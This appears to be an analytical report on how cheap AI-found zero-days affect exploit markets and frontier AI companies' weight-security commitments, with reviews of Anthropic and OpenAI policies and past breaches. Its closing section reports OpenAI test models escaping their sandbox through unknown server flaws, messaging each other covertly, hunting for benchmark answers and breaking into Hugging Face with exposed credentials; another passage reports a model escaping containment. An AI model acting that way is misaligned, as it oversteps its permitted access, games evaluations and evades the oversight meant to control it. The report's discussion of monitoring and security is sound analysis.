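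Disclosure doesn't always end an exploit's usefulness. Ellis points out that software makers take a median of about 15 days to release a patch after an attack becomes public, and users then have to install it. Chinese state hacking groups often pass an exploit down to less skilled teams after the victim has noticed it. When Microsoft patched a flaw in its Exchange email software in 2021, several Chinese groups were attacking unpatched servers within a day. Earlier disclosure therefore protects a company only if it installs patches quickly.

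### The half-day

In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (August 2026) proposed the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that a buyer has to assume the flaw will not stay secret for long.

D'Antoine expects half-days to be most common in the most popular software. Many of the best exploit developers now work for AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models on the products they know best. Those are the products exploit buyers most want to attack.

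Buyers of half-days take on extra risks. They usually cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it, and a rival may already have the same one. If the seller found the flaw with a model that runs on another company's servers, that company may know about it too. D'Antoine thinks the market could swing quickly between too many exploits and too few, depending partly on which open-weight models are available.

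The term "half-day" is useful because it bases an exploit's value on where the flaw is as well as on whether the maker knows about it. But d'Antoine does not measure how much shorter a half-day's life is, and Margin Research works in the exploit business, where sellers and buyers both have reasons to talk about risk. The term also needs a limit, because if it covers every product that somebody has searched with AI, it covers nearly all popular software and no longer separates risky purchases from safe ones.

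The distinction probably applies within an AI company's own systems. The company may use Linux, which many people search for flaws with AI, alongside internal tools that outsiders have never seen. A flaw that an attacker finds in Linux may not last long, while one in the internal tools could last for years unless the company looks for it. To find that flaw, though, the attacker would first need to obtain the tools.

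### AISLE's case that discovery keeps its value

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek disputes the view that AI is turning discovery into a commodity, arguing that it has removed most of the value from easy finds and made the hard ones more valuable. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws and would have little to sell if discovery became a commodity. The article ends by inviting readers to buy an audit.

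Many people use the same few models. If a simple request to a public model reveals a flaw, anyone else who makes that request can find it too, so the finder cannot expect to keep it secret. A flaw that only one system can find keeps its value because it remains exclusive. As models improve, some difficult flaws become easy to find, but the models also become able to find flaws that nobody could find before.

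Vlcek's main evidence is that the highest broker offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million "today". This evidence is weaker than it seems. The figures are offers, not sale prices, and the current ones match the list that Crowdfense published in 2024, before the models that made discovery much cheaper, so they can't show how the market reacted to those models. Better defences or richer customers could also have raised the offers, whether or not discovery became cheaper.

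The evidence on whether different AI systems find the same flaws is better. Vlcek says that different systems searching the same code produce lists of flaws that "barely overlap", and that a customer who compared several products with its own found the same. AISLE also says it found six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. In August 2026 it announced six serious flaws in the video program FFmpeg, one of them 19 years old. Anthropic had searched FFmpeg earlier with Mythos Preview and had evidently missed old flaws.

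The overlap between two systems' findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain in a program. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area. Suppose one system finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and ten appear on both lists. The second system found a quarter of the first one's flaws (10 of 40). If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 120, of which the two systems together have found 60. If only two flaws appeared on both lists, the estimate would rise to 600. The real total is likely to be higher than the estimate, because the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, whereas easy ones tend to appear on both lists.

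If AISLE is right about the small overlap, plenty of flaws remain, and an attacker who finds one has a good chance of keeping it. That would be bad news for defenders who hope AI will shorten the lives of exploits. But it would not make flaws expensive to find. In a program with 600 flaws, many attackers could each find a different one.

XBOW's Chrome exploit also complicates Vlcek's account. After months of preparation, XBOW's specialists used a publicly available model to build a Chrome exploit chain, the kind of rare product that common tools are not supposed to be able to produce. The constraint may therefore be a shortage of people who know how to direct the models, more than a lack of access to an unusual discovery system such as AISLE's.

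Vlcek also points out that some of the most damaging flaws of the past decade were technically unremarkable, and did so much harm because they were in widely used business software that attackers could reach over the internet. One such flaw, in the file-transfer product MOVEit, led to losses in the billions of dollars. This pattern matters more to an AI company than the price of phone exploits. Firewalls are equally exposed, yet exploits for them are cheap by brokers' standards, so an exploit's price is evidently a poor guide to the damage it can do.

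### How both ends of the market could move apart

The two views are compatible if ordinary and rare exploits are sold in different markets. When AI makes simple flaws in neglected software easy to find, more sellers can offer exploits for them and each exploit is less likely to remain exclusive, which pushes the price down. Makers of the best-defended products use the same AI models to remove their easier flaws, so anyone building a complete exploit chain for a phone has to use the harder ones that remain. Governments still want these chains and fewer sellers can supply them, which pushes their price up.

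Ellis predicts a split of this kind, with a small market for the best exploits, a large market for cheap tools, and less in between. Ellis admits that the prediction depends on the middle of the market shrinking, which has not clearly happened. Business equipment such as firewalls may not follow phones and browsers, because its makers have not improved its defences as fast.

An average price could hide the split between ordinary and rare exploits. In a market with 90 ordinary exploits at $50,000 each and ten rare ones at $2 million each, the average is $245,000. If the ordinary ones fall to $10,000 and the rare ones rise to $3 million, the average rises to $309,000, even though 90 per cent of the exploits have become 80 per cent cheaper. An AI company whose software could be attacked with the ordinary exploits would face far more attackers than before, despite the higher average price.

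The public figures are consistent with such a split but do not establish it. The evidence for the top of the market comes mostly from offers made before 2026, and no price series for the bottom tracks the same product on the same terms.

### What prices can reveal about attackers

Records of repeated sales of exploits for the products an AI company uses would be useful, especially if they included the terms of payment. Suppose the price of a virtual machine escape fell steadily while buyers kept paying in instalments over the same number of months. That would suggest that exploits had become cheaper to make, and the company should expect poorer attackers to have them. If buyers began to delay more of the payment, they would probably be expecting exploits to stop working sooner.

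The few contracts on record show no such change up to mid-2025. Hacking Team paid 60 per cent up front for an exploit in 2015 and the rest in two later payments of 20 per cent. Williams's June 2025 contract for $500,000 split the payment the same way. Two contracts ten years apart are weak evidence, and both predate the models of 2026, but smaller first payments in later contracts would be an early sign that exploits have shorter lives.

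A fall in the premium for exclusivity could be another sign. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for a shared copy of a Fortinet exploit and about $60,000 for exclusive rights, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. If buyers stopped believing that an exploit could stay exclusive, they would have no reason to pay double for exclusive rights.

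Exploit prices do not measure the threat from attackers who develop their own exploits instead of buying them. Some states have always done this, and a criminal group running an open-weight model could now do the same. A company that waits for prices to fall before strengthening its defences might therefore act too late.

Getting into a network can also cost less than an exploit, because criminals sell ready-made access to companies' systems. Most of it sells for between $100 and $10,000, according to research by Positive Technologies in CNews' *доступ к инфраструктуре компаний на теневом рынке можно купить за 100$* (2026). Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports that asking prices rose in the second half of 2025 as sellers concentrated on larger and more valuable organisations. A frontier AI company would presumably be among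 the more expensive targets, and an attacker with access to its office network would still have much more to do to reach the weights.

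## What AI companies have promised about weight security

In May 2025 Anthropic published a list of the attackers it aimed to keep away from its model weights and named some it did not aim to stop, including about ten non-state groups that could build attacks from zero-days. If AI gives many more criminals that ability, Anthropic's promise will either become harder to keep or cover fewer attackers, depending on whether the exception is limited to those ten or so groups or applies to anyone with the ability.

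The sentence is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's safety framework, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect that July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes that company's protections but names no outside attacker.

The two companies' promises are not a reliable guide to what other developers have promised. METR, the non-profit that first proposed policies of this kind, warns in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that each policy "is unique and reflects a distinct approach", although it lists at least nine features that the policies tend to share, including conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy.

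| Document | Attackers covered | Attackers left out | Kind of promise | Use of RAND's levels | What prompts a revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, untargeted state hacking | States that target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups, employees who can get access to the weights | An outcome, supported by required controls | Cites RAND's study as guidance but adopts no level | Safeguards need fresh approval at least once a year |
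| Anthropic, version 3.4, its own plan (July 2026) | No list; research aims at the best-resourced attackers | No list | Protections at least as strong as before, plus public goals | None | A risk report every three to six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, advice to the industry (July 2026) | From small teams to leading states, depending on the model | Developers that follow the same safety rules | An outcome, but not binding on Anthropic | Roughly SL4 for the more dangerous models | Anthropic expects to revise it as knowledge of threats improves |
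| OpenAI (May 2026) | Employees and contractors; no outside attacker named | None named | A list of controls | None | A review at least every 12 months |

### The ten groups that Anthropic left out

Version 2.2 divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All of Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, which required security that could probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was for more dangerous models, such as one that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3.

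The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime among the attackers in scope. State programmes were included only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", which excluded a state that built a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

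In Anthropic's commitment on weight security, the exclusion most relevant to cheap zero-days is for "a small number (~10) of non-state actors with state-level resourcing or backing". Anthropic described these groups as able to develop new attack chains using zero-days.

Suppose an ordinary criminal gang uses AI to build up a supply of zero-days. It now has the technical ability that Anthropic described, but not the state-level resources. Under a strict reading, Anthropic's promise still covers the gang, so the company has to keep out a much more capable attacker than it expected in 2025. Someone could read the promise more loosely and treat the ability to build zero-day attacks as proof of state-level resources. The gang would then be excluded, and Anthropic could keep its promise while protecting its weights from fewer attackers.

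The risk of theft depends heavily on the number of excluded groups. If each group had a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and their attempts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40 per cent with ten groups and more than 99 per cent with 100. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and most groups would never try. But a company that accepts the risk from ten groups may not be willing to accept the risk from 100.

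The strict reading fits Anthropic's reasons better. Anthropic excluded the most capable attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". That is plausible for a state that already employs weapons scientists. But a gang that has just acquired zero-days has no weapons scientists, so a stolen model might help it a great deal. By Anthropic's reasoning, such a gang should have stayed in scope.

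Version 2.2 required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least annually and to plan how it would revise its account of the threats, but it did not require the company to act as soon as attackers improved. Anthropic was also watching for AI models that could carry out sophisticated hacking, such as "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains". It planned to test models, consult experts and consider limiting access to the most capable ones, and it said that a model with this ability might need stronger safeguards, such as the ASL-3 security standard. But that standard did not cover attacks by the ten groups, and Anthropic did not say whether it would change the list of excluded attackers if such a model gave many other groups the same skill.

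### Employees who can reach the weights

In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its promise about insiders in version 2.2. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A "basic" insider can do neither. Among insiders, ASL-3 covered only basic ones, so it excluded the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is more demanding on this point because it aims to stop insiders with significant access.

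In the change log, Anthropic gave different reasons for the two kinds of dangerous ability that triggered ASL-3. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way to get a model to answer almost any forbidden request) than through theft. For models that could automate AI research, it was mainly worried that the model would sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft.

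The argument about weapons has a weakness, because a single thief can give everyone a model by publishing its weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic could still be right that jailbreaks are the more likely route. It based its case partly on how few employees might be capable of theft.

Cheap exploits could increase that number. An employee without permission to access the weights might find a flaw in an internal system and use it to reach them. Anthropic's definition would still class that person as a basic insider, since they had no authorised access. The promise would therefore cover them, but it would be harder to keep.

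In October 2024 Anthropic published a fairly detailed but non-binding description of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Employees would need a colleague's approval and a physical security key to access the weights, and their access would be temporary. Their computers would run only approved software, and fake model weights would serve as bait for intruders. In version 2.2, Anthropic also expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

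### The end of the duty to pause

Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it, the company could use temporary measures that offered the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no such measures were available, it would delete the weights. For any new model that was at least as capable, Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

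In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a plan that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

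In its February announcement, reposted as *responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic also cited RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers was "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. RAND wrote this only about SL5, so this is a good reason not to promise SL5 but a weaker reason not to promise SL4.

Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large teams of AI researchers. For less capable models that could help people make known weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights".

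Anthropic could carry out its own plan in full and still fall well short of its own advice. For the model that could help develop new weapons, it intends to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of dangerous uses. ASL-3 did not cover states that specifically targeted the company, while SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by such states.

Anthropic's plan for automated AI research includes "moonshot" security projects, which are ambitious research into ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. The company had started these by April 2026, according to its version history. It also intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments".

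Even SL4 might be too low for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that stolen weights would not help anyone, including groups backed by leading states, cause a catastrophe. Those states might well treat such a model as a top-priority target, and RAND designed SL5, not SL4, to defend against top-priority operations.

### What version 3.4 would require if criminals had zero-days

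Anthropic's plan would not clearly require a response if a criminal group gained a supply of zero-days today. Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". A company could leave its measures unchanged while attackers improved and still say they were as robust as before, even though they would stop fewer attackers. The promise is more flexible still because Anthropic adds that "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers", a caveat that would apply to a criminal group with new zero-days.

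The industry recommendations depend more directly on who might attack. For a model that could help develop new weapons, the required security "depends on the capabilities of the strongest and most plausible threat actors" that are outside a credible system of safety rules. Hostile states probably set that standard already, so a stronger criminal gang would raise it only if the gang became more capable than those states.

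Cheap zero-days would matter more for models that could help make known weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument would be much harder to make if a small team could have 50 zero-days. Precautions against opportunistic theft might not be enough to stop a team that had spent months collecting flaws to use against one target.

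Anthropic dropped fixed lists of future controls because it found them "overly rigid", and now prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address. This could work well as attackers change, because a company can complete a checklist and still be insecure, but an argument that assumes criminals have few zero-days fails once they have many. Someone still has to notice that the argument has failed, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) usually decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate.

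Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must describe the threats it considered and how well its security works. It publishes extra analyses between reports only when it has a model significantly more capable or dangerous than those it has already assessed. A sudden improvement in criminals' abilities would not trigger one, so several months could pass before the public learned whether Anthropic had changed its assumptions.

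Outside review of a report is required only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, asks for a review. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed and can publish their disagreements. They would be well placed to ask how many zero-days Anthropic assumes an attacker has.

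### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic could still pause voluntarily under its February policy, as it stated explicitly in version 3.1 in April. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January.

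*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The pause was mainly meant to improve alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

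*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company is prepared to postpone pretraining further if necessary. These steps are a competitive sacrifice, because Anthropic's American competitors are, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than a few months ahead or behind.

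The delay resembles the pause that version 2.2 would have required, but it was voluntary, and Anthropic can choose differently next time. In 2025 the policy required Anthropic to implement ASL-3 security before it could resume training. Unless Anthropic publishes an equally clear test for the new standard, outsiders will not be able to tell in January whether it has improved its security enough or has decided to stop waiting.

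Better protection for weights would make sense against spies and disloyal employees even if zero-days were as expensive as ever, so the delay is not evidence that Anthropic has changed its view of criminals. Six weeks may be long enough to finish improvements already under way, but is probably too short to redesign the systems a company uses to train and run its models.

### OpenAI's controls and the missing attacker

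OpenAI aims to protect its weights and other critical assets "from unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", whoever the attacker is. This sounds broader than Anthropic's 2025 promise, which had explicit exclusions, but it is harder to test because OpenAI has not said which attackers it can stop. If a state had stolen weights protected under version 2.2, anyone could have checked whether Anthropic had claimed to be able to stop that state.

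OpenAI describes its security controls but doesn't tie any of them to one of RAND's levels. It says it encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and requires more than one person to approve access. It also screens employees and contractors, monitors them for unusual activity, and blocks most outgoing connections from the isolated environments in which its models run. It hires outside testers and holds certificates for several general security standards, such as ISO 27001.

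OpenAI lists its encryption and access controls under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights". Its wider security programme covers model weights in general, but readers cannot tell whether released models get every control on the list. That matters because a released model's weights have to be stored on many more machines, and a thief might prefer an older model that is easier to reach.

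Zero-days do appear elsewhere in the framework, where OpenAI sorts its models into three tiers by how much they could help attackers. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations substantial help, for example by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A Tier 3 model can find and build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

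OpenAI uses these tiers to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It does not say that it should expect thieves to be better equipped once a model reaches Tier 3, although someone with access to that model, or to a competitor's equivalent, might use it against OpenAI. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to making this connection by saying that a model able to discover new zero-day exploit chains might need ASL-3 security.

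OpenAI reviews the framework at least once every 12 months. Its legal department may take into account incidents elsewhere in the industry and "changes in frontier model capabilities and related technologies", which clearly include cheap AI discovery of zero-days. The review might lead to stronger security controls, but OpenAI commits only to considering whether the framework is adequate. It would publish any important change within 30 days of making it.

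In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI accepts that AI is changing "the speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity". It thinks defenders have a temporary advantage and wants governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI acknowledges the problem more clearly here than in the security chapter of its framework. A company that expects attacks to become cheaper has good reason to state which attackers it can stop now.

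On 2 November 2026 OpenAI also announced that researchers from Cathedral, the start-up that had recently got into Anthropic's business systems, would use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences. This could reduce the number of flaws a thief could exploit, especially in internal software that few outsiders have examined. But the testing is only planned, and OpenAI's framework does not require the company to repeat it whenever attackers' models improve.

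### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in the late summer and autumn of 2026, both times because of what its own models had done. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal hacking tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

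OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy still in use alongside the newer framework, has a lower threshold, "High", and a higher one, "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. This is useful for weight security because a thief can steal a model before its release.

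According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, OpenAI responded by isolating untrusted code more strictly, cutting off models' access to the internet and reducing permissions on its systems. On 20 September, however, another research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) connects this escape to a second pause, which lasted until 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models.

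During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour that makes a rigorous argument difficult.

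In November, OpenAI described the resulting system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and release to customers, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

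These measures are mainly meant to prevent a model from escaping, but preventing theft also requires keeping intruders out. Some of the measures do both. Disconnecting a training cluster from the internet makes it harder for an outside attacker to reach the cluster and to copy several terabytes of weights out of it. But OpenAI cannot protect the weights of released models this way, because customers reach those models through the internet. The 35-second halt stops a model from producing output but would not stop an intruder from copying its weights.

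A safety case could also cover theft. Suppose OpenAI argued that a criminal group could not get through two of its defences because the group would need a separate zero-day for each. OpenAI would have to state how many zero-days it assumed the group had, and readers could see that the argument had to change when that number rose. OpenAI's September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating misbehaving models. They would help outsiders judge its protection against thieves only if OpenAI extended them to theft and published the assumptions.

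### What Europe and California ask for

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* largely to meet two sets of legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the EU, OpenAI has to explain how it assesses and reduces serious risks and how it ensures "adequate cybersecurity protection".

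OpenAI's published framework does not state which tier of attacker the company can stop, which suggests OpenAI thinks neither set of rules requires it to say so publicly. The document only summarizes the framework that OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the fuller version may name the attackers the company expects. Regulators could then know more about OpenAI's assumptions than the public does.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and says it addresses the specific definitions in laws such as SB 53 in other documents. Its recommendation of SL4 is therefore advice to the industry, not a description of what the law requires.

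The EU rules could still make OpenAI respond to cheap zero-days. OpenAI has to keep a report on each covered model explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for this judgement "has been materially undermined". The examples it gives are a more capable version of the model, a riskier use of it, and a serious incident. OpenAI also says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold.

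If OpenAI wrote that a model's risks were acceptable partly because criminals were unlikely to steal the weights, evidence that a criminal group could now do so using newly acquired zero-days would undermine that judgement, and OpenAI would have to reconsider it. If OpenAI never stated that assumption, the same evidence could wait for its next routine decision about whether to update the report. OpenAI makes that decision every six months for its most capable models.

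## How AI companies have been breached so far

No attacker is known to have bought an expensive exploit in the confirmed break-ins at AI companies. One attacker guessed a password, a Google employee copied secrets from the company's network, and prosecutors say an OpenAI employee bugged a conference room. Only one episode clearly required previously unknown software flaws. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing found such flaws themselves and used them to break into another company.

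The table lists seven incidents that a company or government has described on the record. None is a confirmed theft of closed model weights, and the case against the OpenAI employee is still an allegation.

| Incident | Attacker | Way in | Known cost or effort | What the attacker reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's email service**, 2023 | Chinese hacking group | A stolen Microsoft key; nobody has established how the group got it | Unknown | Email at 22 organisations | The US State Department, a customer, noticed |
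| **Microsoft's own email**, 2023–24 | Russian intelligence | A guessed password | Unknown, probably low | Email of senior leaders and other staff, later some source code | Microsoft noticed after six or seven weeks |
| **Google**, charges in 2024 | An employee (convicted in 2026) | Access to the company network | Unknown | AI trade secrets | Google noticed suspicious uploads |
| **OpenAI's research systems**, May to July 2026 | OpenAI's own models | Unknown flaws in a software server | "Substantial" computing, no price given | The internet, then control of a research cluster | A security alert on 19 July |
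| **Hugging Face**, July 2026 | The same models | Exposed credentials and unknown flaws | No price given | Some internal datasets and many credentials | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring |
| **OpenAI's offices**, September 2026 | An employee (alleged, denied) | A hidden recording device | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI staff found the device after about two days |
| **Anthropic's business systems**, reported October 2026 | Cathedral, a security start-up | Flaws in other companies' software | Under 12 hours | Salaries, internal messages and other business data | Anthropic detected part of it, and Cathedral reported it |

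### A guessed password and a stolen key at Microsoft

Microsoft develops AI models and runs data centres that host other companies' models. In January 2024 it disclosed that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of some employees, including senior leaders and security staff, since late November. The American and British governments link the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication, then used the account's permissions to get into the email. Microsoft said the attack did not result from a flaw in its products.

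Russian intelligence needed only a password, though it could presumably have afforded an exploit. Using an exploit would have risked revealing the flaw to one of the companies best able to fix it.

Microsoft reported in March 2024 that the group had then used information from the stolen emails to reach other internal systems, including some that held source code.

An earlier break-in, in 2023, is harder to classify. A Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft key to pass as a legitimate user and read email at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in 2024 that Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key. The group may have used a costly exploit, or may have found the key where someone had carelessly left it.

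### Employees at Google and OpenAI

Employees can take secrets without using a software exploit. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Google employee, for copying AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account. According to the indictment, Ding was secretly working with AI companies in China at the time. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

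On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The authorities arrested him on 9 October.

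Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Ifeng's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the dispute over a possible link to a government. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. The defence says this person is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem.

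On 24 November a judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. He must pay half, and three friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports.

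The device could not have copied any weights, whoever planted it, but it might have recorded research results and business plans, which executives often discussed in that room. Participants in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic secrets worried about such conversations and ranked human intelligence gathering as the most serious threat. Cheaper software exploits would make little difference to an attacker with physical access to the television.

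### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the American government's defunct cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into the company's internal systems. The agents, which had been running for less than 12 hours, exploited flaws in Anthropic's third-party administrative and sales software, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on the *Washington Post*. They gained access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

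Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the agents' access the same day. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

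Abdullahi reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The exposed data also included some customers' contact and account details.

It is unclear whether the software's makers already knew about the flaws. If they did, the agents may have done little more than find an unpatched product. If they didn't, a start-up's agents found and used unknown flaws in half a day, which would be much stronger evidence that such flaws have become cheap. The 12 hours also exclude the time Cathedral spent building its agents, which may have been long. XBOW's Chrome exploit took six days, but only after months of preparation.

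Anthropic's account of its monitoring is somewhat encouraging, but the company says it detected only part of what Cathedral did. A thief would also have tried harder to avoid the alarms than Cathedral, which had no reason to hide for long because it intended to report what it found.

Almost every company faces this risk because it buys software from others. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding start-up Cognition, told the *Washington Post* that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem. An AI company can use its best models to search its own code for flaws, but it may have no right or practical way to do the same with a supplier's sales software.

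### The models that broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system got in through a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploads. It then collected credentials and spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that the system had tampered with public models or datasets.

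Nobody at Hugging Face knew whose AI it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a more capable research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how a test of its models' hacking ability led to a break-in. To measure this ability, OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards and gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked on isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from a server inside OpenAI that had some internet access.

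The models exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to get onto the internet. They also used the server to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended many of them to work alone. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the models discussed in their messages. Some models looked for the answers elsewhere and found that Hugging Face might have them.

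On 10 July one model found 14 working Hugging Face account credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Over the next two days, models exploited two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and gained control of machines there. The models probably could not have taken over the machines without these flaws, but they might have managed without the exposed credentials, because anyone can open a Hugging Face account.

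This makes the episode the clearest case in the table where unknown flaws were essential. The models found flaws in whatever blocked them, so they did not need a stock of exploits. RAND described this target-specific approach in 2024, when it took far more skilled labour.

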